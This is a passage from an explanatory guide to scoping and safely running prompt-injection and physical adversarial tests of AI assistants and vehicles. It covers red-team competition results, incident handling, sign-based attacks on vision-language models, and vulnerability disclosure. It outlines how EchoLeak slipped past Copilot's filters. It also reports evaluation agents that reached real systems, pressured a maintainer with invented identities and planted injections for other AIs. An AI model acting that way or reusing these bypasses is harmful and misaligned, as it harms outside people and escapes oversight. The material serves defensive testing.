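Dziemian and colleagues' data come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants could see the whole conversation that the agent would read and knew which tool call they had to cause, so the researchers treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. The competition now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. It also lists a three-week bug bounty, also run by Gray Swan, for attacks on the software that runs agents in products.

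In March and April 2026, another competition let participants submit automated attackers and defenders. In the organisers' trial run, described in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a standard attacker targeted one small open model 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three in which it never succeeded. An insurer would learn very little about its own assistant from an average over all 21.

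An earlier Gray Swan challenge, held with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It covered 44 harmful behaviours and paid out $171,800 (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and more than 62,000 successes. It gives average success rates of 27.1% for indirect injection, 5.7% for direct injection and 12.7% for all attacks. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives only about 3.4%, so the two calculations must weight or count attempts differently. Anyone who quotes a success rate should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

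In LLMail-Inject, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails. The organisers used what they learned in the first phase to strengthen the defences for the second. In that second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defences combined. Because the organisers had changed several things at once, they can't say which change helped most.

The contest also showed that fixed test sets can miss attacks that work. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, fewer than 5% of attacks in existing test sets succeeded, compared with 32% of the contest emails. For GPT-5, the success rate was at most 0.2% on existing tests of agents and about 23% on the contest emails. The existing test sets used a few templates that developers could train against, whereas many contest emails read like messages from a colleague. The replay of the contest emails left out the detectors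 and counted an unauthorised tool call as a success, so its rates are not comparable with the contest's end-to-end rate.

Results also depend on which model the payloads first succeeded against. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but those from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A firm that collects its payloads from easy targets can therefore make a stronger assistant look safe without testing it properly.

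Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed Fernando Irarrázaval's AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and tried to extract a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent and equally good, the true success rate would be below about 0.05%. But the average participant sent only three emails, far fewer than successful LLMail-Inject teams usually needed, so the result is better evidence about casual attackers than about persistent ones. The volume of mail also led Google to suspend the account, which is a good reason to agree limits with the mail provider before testing.

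The firm should use a fixed set of attacks to compare versions of the claims assistant, and give a skilled tester a set number of adaptive attempts to look for new weaknesses. It should report that number with the results.

### Tests that reached outside organisations

The Google DeepMind work shows that AI agents are now useful attackers, but the testing firm has to control them. In 2026, agents in several security tests acted against people and organisations unrelated to the tests. The agents in the two cases below were solving hacking exercises, not testing an email assistant, but a firm that lets an agent write and send payloads faces the same problem.

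Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, at three organisations in all. In one case the model obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of real data.

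The first review missed an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident that happened in January but that Anthropic didn't discover until August.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model providers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. An agent used invented identities to pressure a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also tried to plant prompt injections where other people's AI systems might read and follow them. AISI found no resulting harm.

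The rates in the two reports are not comparable because Anthropic searched a large and varied set of runs, while AISI studied one hard exercise under unusually permissive conditions. Neither report shows how often an agent would leave the scope of an injection test.

The two organisations also have different evidence on whether better instructions would have helped. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The newest of its three models stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, although an older one carried on. AISI later tested this on Mythos 5. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the agent attacked just as often when researchers edited its summary of its work so far to state that the target was a real person with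 no connection to the test.

Clear instructions are still worth writing, because they cost little and may prevent some accidents. But nobody can promise a loss adjuster that their system is safe from the test if the only protection is a sentence in an agent's prompt. A technical limit has to enforce every important rule in the scope:

- The mail server rejects every recipient except the firm's own address.
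- The network allows connections only to listed systems.
- The agent's credentials open the fake customer database and nothing else.
- Software outside the agent counts messages and spending, and cuts it off at the agreed limits.
- A monitor watches the run as it happens and can stop it without waiting for a person.

The firm should check each limit before the first payload, for example by sending a harmless email to a forbidden address and confirming that the server blocks it. Anthropic says that measures such as checking all internet connections before a test and monitoring during it could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

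These limits make a test less realistic, and AISI had given its agents internet access to make its tests more realistic. It paused its highest-risk tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, having tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The firm can keep much of the realism in its tests of the claims assistant by giving an agent an imitation website or mailbox instead of the real one.

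### Stopping, containing and notifying

If a payload, a marker or one of the firm's agents turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, the people running the test need a procedure they can follow without first working out why.

1. **Stop.** Whoever notices it stops all related runs, including those that look normal. AISI ended every run of its exercise and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.
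2. **Contain.** The firm cuts its agents off from the network. The insurer disconnects the assistant's tools and moves unread payloads out of its reach. Both isolate the affected machines without wiping them, so that the logs survive.
3. **Call.** The firm rings the insurer's named contact. If a model provider, cloud host or mail company is involved, the insurer calls it too.
4. **Trace.** Both sides search for every marker and payload string, and review earlier runs as well as the one that raised the alarm.
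5. **Notify.** The insurer and the firm tell every outside person or organisation affected what reached them, when it arrived, how to recognise it, what to delete or change, and whom to ring. They do this before they know the full cause. Telling a vendor about a flaw in its product is a separate job with its own timetable.
6. **Restart.** Before the insurer's named person restarts the test, somebody adds a technical limit that would have prevented the incident.

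The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI's alert did not come until 28 July. AISI isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but this did not make up for the delay in detection. The alert came from a general security monitor, as nobody had built one to watch the exercise itself.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the activity, so an outside organisation that stays silent may not know what has happened.

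### Removing what the test left behind

Testers have to remove planted material whether the test ends on schedule or in an emergency. One of AISI's agents left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub, the site where much of this happened, to remove the remaining material and notify users. A forgotten payload could influence the insurer's later test runs in much the same way.

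The insurer should first delete the original files and emails, since an index that updates overnight could otherwise copy them back in. It should then remove every index entry linked to their identification numbers, because a search for the payload's unique string would miss passages that don't contain it.

Caches hold temporary copies of search results or answers to save time. Emptying the whole cache is usually simplest, since the software can rebuild it. The model provider may hold some copies, so the insurer should ask how long the provider keeps them and whether it can delete them early.

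An assistant's memory is harder to clean because its notes may paraphrase a payload and leave out the unique string, so a text search can miss them. If restoring the memory saved before the test would erase genuine work, the insurer's staff can instead use the log to find every session that read a payload and delete the notes from those sessions.

Staff should then inspect the index and memory directly, since that check doesn't depend on how the model responds. If they also ask the assistant the questions that used to retrieve the payload, they should ask each one many times, because one normal answer is weak evidence that the payload is gone.

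## Testing through signs, cameras and other sensors

When a claimant sends a photograph of a flooded kitchen, a claims assistant that can interpret images may assess the damage and also read a note stuck to the fridge. Cars, drones and robots take in most of their data through cameras and other sensors, so anyone who can put an object in view can feed them data without sending a message. A payload that works on a moving vehicle can also injure people, which limits where a firm can test it.

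### How an altered object changes the answer

A camera records a scene as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A classifier combines those numbers in many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "stop" or "speed limit 45", and assigns the image to the category with the highest score. An attacker can look for small colour changes that each push the scores slightly in the same direction. Together, these changes may alter the classifier's answer even though a person still sees a stop sign, perhaps a worn one.

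On a real road, the pattern also has to work from different distances and angles, and after printing. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for a single pattern that worked across many photographs. In simplified form, they looked for the pattern *d* that made this total as small as possible:

*w* × size(*d*) + printing error(*d*) + average of *J*(*f*(photo with *d*), target)

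Here *f* is the classifier, and *J* measures how far its answer is from the category the attacker wants. The average covers photographs under varied conditions, both real and simulated. The size term, weighted by *w*, keeps the change small, and the printing term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The researchers confined the pattern to patches that resembled graffiti.

### The stop-sign dispute

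Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier they had built read it as "speed limit 45". In stationary tests, the classifier made this error at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The classifier read the sign as "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames, but it recognised an unaltered sign in every frame checked. The frames came from very few drives, so they are not independent trials, and the 84.8% figure is less precise than it looks.

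The researchers cropped each image by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that a car needs a detector, which searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object and labels it. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

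Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons. Close cropping removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern falls in a different part of the box each time. The classifier also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction used at least 64 by 64, so the stickers had fewer pixels to outweigh in the classifier.

The objection was right about those stickers, but it didn't show that no sticker could fool a detector, and Lu and colleagues didn't claim that it did. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their method had fooled the YOLO detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the pattern from the sign to the camera. This changes whose permission the tester needs, because the sticker is now on somebody's vehicle.

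### Cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. Results from a wider range of cars are much weaker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks, including the stop-sign one, and tried to hide signs from four car models from 2023 and 2024. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on freely available detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars.

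Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. With only three runs per combination, a pattern that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the failures. In three of the four models, once the car had detected a sign, it remembered the sign until it had driven past the place, even if the researchers hid the sign for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the pattern has to work every time the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. If the chance of fooling the car is *x* at each of *m* independent moments, then:

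- chance of hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*
- chance of making the car see a fake one = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* at 50% and *m* at 5, the chances are about 3% and 97%. When the researchers applied a fuller version of this calculation to the stop-sign attack, the attack's average success rate against a detector fell from 57% to under 7%, even though the attacker knew how the detector worked. A firm that reports only the share of frames in which a sign disappeared could therefore greatly overstate the danger.

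The same reasoning suggests a limit to the car tests, which the researchers ran at 5 mph for safety. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect each sign. Some of the 28 failures might have been successes at normal speed.

### Signs that give orders

A sign bearing written instructions can work as an attack even when the model reads it correctly, whereas an altered stop sign relies on the model misreading it. Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text that other software turns into movement. Words in the scene reach this model alongside the operator's instructions, much as the text of an emailed claim does, so a sign can carry an indirect prompt injection.

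*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such signs against several systems. A language model proposed short phrases, and an optimiser then chose the phrase and colours that worked best across a set of images. The attacker knew the target system's standing instructions and could query its model beforehand. The results below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first three tests added the sign digitally to images the optimiser had not used, and the robot-car tests used printed signs.

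| Test | Wrong answer without the sign | Wrong answer with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a safe roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% |
| Drone looking for a particular police car | 0% | 91% |
| Car deciding what to do in street scenes | 2% | 82% |
| Robot car facing an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car facing an obstacle, sign to one side | 4% | 93% |

The sign's wording mattered more than its colours. In the landing test on the images used for optimisation, a good phrase in plain colours worked 26% of the time, a poor phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, and the full method worked 73% of the time. In a separate simulation, where each decision affected what the drone saw next, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

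The robot-car figures measure the model's responses to photographs from the car's camera, so they are not collision rates. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs as well as the signs. A board with neutral words would have been a better control, although the effect is too large for the mere presence of a sign to explain easily. The second model in the study, InternVL, directed the robot car to proceed 17% of the time with no sign present, so its rates of 54% and 42% with signs should be compared with that baseline.

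Attackers may not need to know the vehicle's task. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose the text and its placement without access to the user's question. They report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across 10 models, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. In a small preliminary experiment, models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by name.

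*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers a household or workplace robot that reads a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance. The study's robot software couldn't yet read text in a scene, so the researchers added the words directly to its list of observations. This tests how the language model treats the words, but not whether a camera could have read them.

Making a vehicle ignore all writing would be a poor fix, because it ought to follow some written instructions, such as signs held up by road workers. Burbano and colleagues point out that autonomous cars already struggle with road workers who hold up signs. A car on a public street also can't accept commands only from a short list of people, as a household speaker can, because it has to take directions from strangers.

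### Whether tricking a robot is hacking

Three members of the stop-sign team joined two legal scholars to ask what American computer-crime law makes of all this. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, argued that the law still imagines a hacker as someone who breaks into a computer or disables it, and that nobody can say with confidence whether it covers someone who misleads one. They worked through five invented cases:

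- An abusive man buys a television advert containing a sound that makes his former partner's voice assistant post her location.
- A company founder defaces stop signs near a competitor's driverless-car plant, and a car misses one and injures somebody.
- A shoplifter wears make-up that makes a shop's face-recognition system take her for someone else.
- Teenagers teach a crowd-sourced credit model that skateboarders are cautious people, and one of them gets a loan and defaults.
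- An employee questions a drug-dosing model until he can reconstruct the patient data used to train it.

Calo and colleagues could argue each case either way. The founder and the shoplifter are the most awkward pair because both present a false appearance to a camera. A court that convicted the founder under the CFAA might find it hard to acquit someone who wore the make-up at an airport to avoid surveillance. Calo and colleagues feared that a broad reading of the Act would deter researchers from testing these systems, while a narrow one might let manufacturers neglect the weakness. They wanted Congress to clarify the Act and exempt research into the resilience of AI, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue companies whose products are too easy to trick.

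The CFAA's damage offence requires a transmission. A sign conveys information to a camera, and courts have read "transmission" broadly. Calo and colleagues cite *United States v. Mitra*, in which a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system counted as one, and suggest that the danger to the public influenced the court. But if reflected light is a transmission, every visible object is transmitting. Calo and colleagues thought it a stretch to equate small changes to the visible world with an attack that floods a server.

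Whether the provision applies probably depends on how the tester delivers the payload. Like Mitra, someone who aims a projector or a laser at a sensor emits a signal. A written order to a vehicle that plans in words at least resembles a command. Stickers on a stop sign fit the provision least well.

Damage is harder to show. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) considers a customer who sends an altered image to an online recognition service and gets a wrong answer. It concludes that this is probably not damage, because the system and its data remain intact and available. A prosecutor could reply that a car that stores a false sign reading has a corrupted record, but this argument is weak because the car has accurately stored what its model inferred. A crash that destroys the onboard computer is clearly damage, but the prosecutor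 would have to prove that the defendant intended it.

So a wrong classification alone probably does not satisfy the American offence, although neither paper cites a ruling on an altered sign. Britain's section 3 offence fits a misleading sign more closely, because it does not require a transmission and covers making data unreliable. In both countries, a vehicle owner's consent largely removes the legal problem for that vehicle, but not for other vehicles that pass the sign.

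### Rules the vehicle's owner cannot waive

Road law protects everyone who uses the road, so the test vehicle's owner can't waive it. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put anything on or over a road, or interfere with traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The offence applies even if nobody is hurt. Section 132 of the Highways Act 1980 also prohibits fixing signs or marks to structures on a highway without the highway authority's consent or a reasonable excuse.

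Traffic law in the United States is mostly state law. California's Vehicle Code prohibits anyone without lawful authority from defacing an official traffic sign or attaching anything to it (section 21464). It also prohibits unofficial signs on or in view of a highway that imitate official ones or are meant to direct traffic (section 21465). A test sign on private land could therefore be illegal if drivers can see it from the road.

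Radio law is stricter still, because signals can travel beyond the test site. Section 333 of the US Communications Act prohibits wilful interference with licensed or government radio communications, including GPS signals. The Federal Communications Commission makes no exception for jammers used in people's own vehicles or buildings. In Britain, section 68 of the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes it an offence to use apparatus for the purpose of interfering with radio communications, and section 8 generally requires a licence to transmit. A tester who imitates a satellite signal to give a car a false position is transmitting without a licence and may also mislead other receivers, including those in aircraft. Jamming a car's radar raises the same problem.

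Instead of broadcasting a simulated satellite signal, testers usually feed it into the receiver through a cable. They need to check with the regulator before transmitting even in a shielded room, since shielding can leak. Laser tests of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light, fall outside radio law but need eye-safety controls. Britain's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 makes it an offence to shine a laser at a moving vehicle if it is likely to dazzle or distract the person in control. Outdoor drone tests must follow aviation rules even over the tester's own land.

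### From recordings to a supervised trial

Each stage of testing puts more people and property at risk than the one before, so the firm should move on only when it has a question it can't answer at the current stage.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the model gives a wrong answer on real images, over thousands of repeats | What happens next, because the recording doesn't change when the vehicle brakes or turns |
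| Simulation | How one wrong decision leads to another, including crashes | Effects the simulator leaves out, such as glare, poor printing or a dirty lens |
| Closed track | Whether a printed sign works on the real camera, software and brakes | Behaviour in traffic, or at speeds the site doesn't allow |
| Supervised trial | Whether the vehicle copes with ordinary signs and people after a fix | How it would respond to a hostile sign on a public road, which nobody should put there |

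In the supervised trial, a trained person can take control at any moment, and the vehicle encounters only genuine signs. The trial can show whether a vehicle hardened against hostile writing now also fails to respond to a road worker's board. The operator needs any permission the road authority requires for automated vehicles, and insurance that covers the trial.

The car tests by Wang and colleagues are a good example of work on a closed site. The researchers used the roof of a parking structure with no other vehicles or people present, kept to its 5 mph limit and made sure nobody could see the altered signs from a public road. They also measured the light so that they would not mistake the effect of a cloud for a successful attack. They had borrowed or rented the cars, and a firm that does the same should get permission from the owner as well as from whoever supplies the car.

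### A scope for a private track

Suppose the insurer leases a small driverless vehicle to photograph storm damage on industrial estates. A vision-language model chooses the vehicle's movements, and the insurer wants to know whether a written sign could make it drive towards an obstacle. Tests with recorded images and a simulator suggest that one sign might. The track's owner, the leasing company and the model provider have all agreed in writing to the terms below. They cover the same five questions as the scope for the email test, and also set the number of runs, the measure of success, the forbidden acts and the rules for stopping.

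| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who writes | Two named testers, who may show one printed sign from the approved file |
| Channel | One board beside a marked lane on the private track, facing away from all public roads, on 7 and 8 December 2026 |
| Who may read | The one leased vehicle. The testers keep all other vehicles and drones off the site, and the insurer switches off image sharing with the vehicle's maker |
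| Allowed effect | The model tells the vehicle to proceed towards a foam barrier at no more than 5 mph. A separate brake, which the model can't control, stops it 3 metres short |
| Runs | 20 with the test sign, 20 with neutral words on the same board and 20 with no board, in random order |
| Success | The log shows the order to proceed while the barrier blocks the lane |
| Forbidden | Radio, satellite-navigation or laser signals; people in the lane; changes to the vehicle or to any official sign |
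| Removal | The testers count every printed copy in and out. The insurer clears the vehicle's stored maps and notes, and checks that no image of the sign remains in them |
| Stopping | Anyone on site may press the emergency stop. A person or unlisted vehicle on the track, a loose board or a failed brake check ends the run. Only the insurer's safety manager may restart |

Before the first run each day, the testers check the brake and the emergency stop with no sign on the board. Between runs, they clear any memory the vehicle keeps of places it has visited.

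If rain closes the track on the second day, the firm can't move the remaining runs to the insurer's car park, because staff and visitors park there and their cars may have cameras that read signs. The track owner's agreement also doesn't cover the car park. The firm would have to write a new scope or wait for dry weather.

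## Reporting and publishing what was found

Suppose a marker from one of the fake customer records has arrived in the firm's mailbox. The firm could report that the model follows instructions planted in an email, or that the application lets a stranger's email trigger a look-up and an outgoing message. Both descriptions are accurate, but each would call for a different company to make the repair, and the second description is much more likely to get a public identifier.

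### Which part is the vulnerability

Those identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps a public catalogue of security flaws so that people know they are discussing the same one. It authorises other organisations, many of them software vendors, to assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

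NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model following hostile text is computing an output from an input, as it always does, and that the flaw is in the software that gave the model access to something valuable and didn't check its output. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault. It also questions whether a CVE identifier for a model would help users fix anything, or would only repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training, because users can identify that model and stop using it.

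The argument is good on remedies but overstates how alike models are. When researchers replayed the same successful attacks on two generations of Gemini, they worked almost three times as often on the older one, a difference that would matter to an insurer choosing between them. But success rates change with each update, so a catalogue entry is a poor place to record them. The CVE Program's own AI working group leans towards NVIDIA's view. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group found that most issues arise in applications of models, and it has drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get an identifier.

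The rules forbid refusing an identifier merely because a product uses AI. But under the same rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector is not usually a vulnerability, so a payload that only slips past an injection filter probably doesn't qualify. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. If there is none, they all share one. There is arguably a secure way to use a language model, because an assistant that can't send anything out can't leak a customer's file, although this restriction makes the assistant less useful. On that reading, each leaking application needs its own identifier.

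Counting entries won't show how common prompt injection is. CIRCL's copy of the *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the companion list of weakness types, listed 29 vulnerabilities under prompt injection in November 2026. That count leaves out EchoLeak, the best-known case, because Microsoft filed it under a broader injection category.

### Who receives the report

A hired firm reports to the insurer and normally needs the insurer's agreement before telling anyone else. The insurer can then pass each finding to whoever can change the affected part.

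| What the test showed | Who can change it | Public identifier |
|---|---|---|
| An email makes the claims assistant send out another customer's record | The insurer, which decides what the tools may do | Unlikely, since the CVE rules advise against numbering products that were never publicly available |
| The model obeys one class of payload unusually often | The model provider | Unlikely |
| A purchased email tool ignores a setting that limits recipients | The tool's maker | Likely |

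Finding the right recipient for a report can take weeks. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, from the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in a coding assistant and how it was reported. Tenable asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025. GitHub replied that reports had to go through HackerOne, which Tenable said it couldn't use. On 6 August, Tenable noticed that the assistant's code had become public and that its security file directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Microsoft opened a case the same day. The vendor eventually decided that the flaw was not a security issue, because it expected it to be handled by the editor's Workspace Trust feature, which asks users whether they trust a project's files.

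That answer relies on the user's decision to trust a folder instead of a technical limit. This is a reasonable defence if the warning tells people that a file's name could steer their assistant, but it is weak if people click through the warning to start work.

### EchoLeak, from discovery to publication

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent about three months studying how it worked. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could send an employee an email and later receive confidential data from Copilot. They reported the flaw, which they called EchoLeak, to Microsoft.

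Four safeguards failed in turn, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains for the finders:

1. Microsoft's injection detector passed the email, because its instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
3. The same gap applied to images, which a browser loads automatically, so the employee didn't have to click. The address of the image contained the stolen data.
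4. The page allowed images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other sites on request, and it passed the data on.

The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack, but the employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote one email that appeared to cover many workplace subjects.

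Microsoft first tried to repair the flaw in April and found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the completed server-side fix to May. Aim waited for the fix, and both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side", partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

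The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scored the loss of confidentiality as high. Only Microsoft also counted some loss of integrity and judged that the damage spread beyond the component that contained the flaw. So the disagreement over where an injection flaw sits affects its severity score as well as who receives the report.

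Neither Microsoft nor Aim knew of any attack that had harmed a customer. Aim was inconsistent about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the company's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's *EchoLeak* states that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails.

Microsoft told customers that they had nothing to install and published few details of the repair. Reddy and Gujral report, at second hand, that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content and offered ways to stop Copilot from accessing external messages. In July, Microsoft (2025) described several layers of defence, including software that blocks known ways of leaking data.

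These measures blocked particular routes by which data could leave, but the model still reads a stranger's email and an employee's files in one stretch of text. Microsoft now tells developers in its guidance to expect some injections to succeed. On 4 June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw in the same product that let an outsider obtain information through command injection. The brief description doesn't connect this flaw with EchoLeak, but it had the same kind of effect.

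### Four Copilot reports that Microsoft rejected

In January 2026, security engineer John Russell publicly described four problems in Copilot that he had reported to Microsoft. According to TecnetOne, they included direct and indirect prompt injections that exposed the system prompt. He had also got a forbidden file type past the upload filter by encoding it, and had run commands in the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as closing the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", so Microsoft gave them no severity score and did not promise a fix.

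A week later, Microsoft patched Reprompt, a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker extract a person's files, location and chat history after that person clicked one link. The leak could continue after the victim closed Copilot. The two cases show that Microsoft distinguishes between taking data from somebody else's account, as Reprompt did, and a user getting more out of their own session, which is mostly what Russell's findings showed.

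The line is defensible, because an upload filter is the kind of imperfect barrier that the CVE rules usually exclude, and commands run in an isolated environment harm nobody else unless they escape it. Russell's best point is about indirect injection. If a stranger's document can make Copilot reveal its instructions, it may also be able to make Copilot reveal something more valuable, and a company that closes the case because the first effect was harmless may never find out whether it can.

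The catalogue does include a flaw close to one of the findings Microsoft wouldn't accept from Russell. The entry, added on 11 November 2026, is for a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS, whose logged-in users could extract its system prompt. Products are treated differently partly because the organisation responsible for each one, often its vendor, gets the first chance to assign or refuse a number. If it refuses one for a flaw that is already public, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. A finder who disagrees can also file a formal dispute, and should include evidence of an effect on another person.

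### What a 90-day deadline means here

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it, and the parties publish at an agreed time. A deadline keeps the vendor from postponing publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days customary. It publishes at 90 days if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw by then, and otherwise generally 30 days after the fix. No law requires the 90-day deadline. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, uses 45 days by default, and the CVE Program sets no deadline.

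Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak would have missed the 90-day limit. Counting from any day in January, the limit expired by 1 May, when Microsoft had tried one repair but had not yet discovered that it was inadequate. Publication then would have given attackers a working method against a product whose customers couldn't install a fix themselves. But a finder who always waits for a complete repair gives up the only way to put pressure on the vendor, and an injection flaw may never be completely repaired.

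A deadline works better if it is for stopping a particular effect of the attack. The insurer may not be able to stop its model from following planted text, but it can, by a given day, stop the assistant from emailing one customer's record to another. The finder's first message should therefore name the effect and the date by which it has to stop. If the vendor can only make the attack less likely, the finder can publish on that date what the attack does, how often it worked and what customers can switch off. The CVE rules recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

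The same method often works on several products. Checkmarx found that both Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini could leak data through images and similar content in their answers. Willison's list *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes similar cases from many vendors into 2026. If the finder gives each vendor a separate deadline, the first vendor to publish exposes the others' customers. The finder can instead tell all the vendors known to be affected on the same day and set one publication date. A coordination centre can handle the messages if there are many. Nobody can notify every developer who has built something similar, so some will have to learn of the problem from the published report. Aim hoped its article would alert other vendors in this way.

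Vendors can change their servers without announcing it, so when a payload stops working, the finder can't tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, the model provider released an update or the attempts failed by chance. With ordinary software, version numbers settle the question, but the EchoLeak record has only a dash for the affected version of Copilot. Repeated trials help only if the payload was fairly reliable, because one that used to work 5% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time even if nothing had changed.

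Finders should collect their evidence before they report, including control runs, exact times and complete replies. They should ask the vendor to confirm that it reproduced the effect and, later, to give the date of any change it made. They also need permission for reruns, since some programmes forbid using a flaw after the first proof.

### Publishing the payload

Ravia's account of EchoLeak includes the wording and link formats that the researchers used. Readers can check the claims, other vendors can try the same attack on their own products, and developers of detectors get one of the real examples that Ravia says are scarce. The wording also shows that the email escaped detection by sounding like an instruction to a colleague. A vague description would have been less convincing on that point, particularly from a company that sells the remedy.

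However, an attacker can copy a published payload without understanding it. Fixing one vendor's product doesn't protect another's, and small developers may not read security blogs. Another hazard, specific to this kind of flaw, is that an AI system asked to summarise the published article will read the payload in it.

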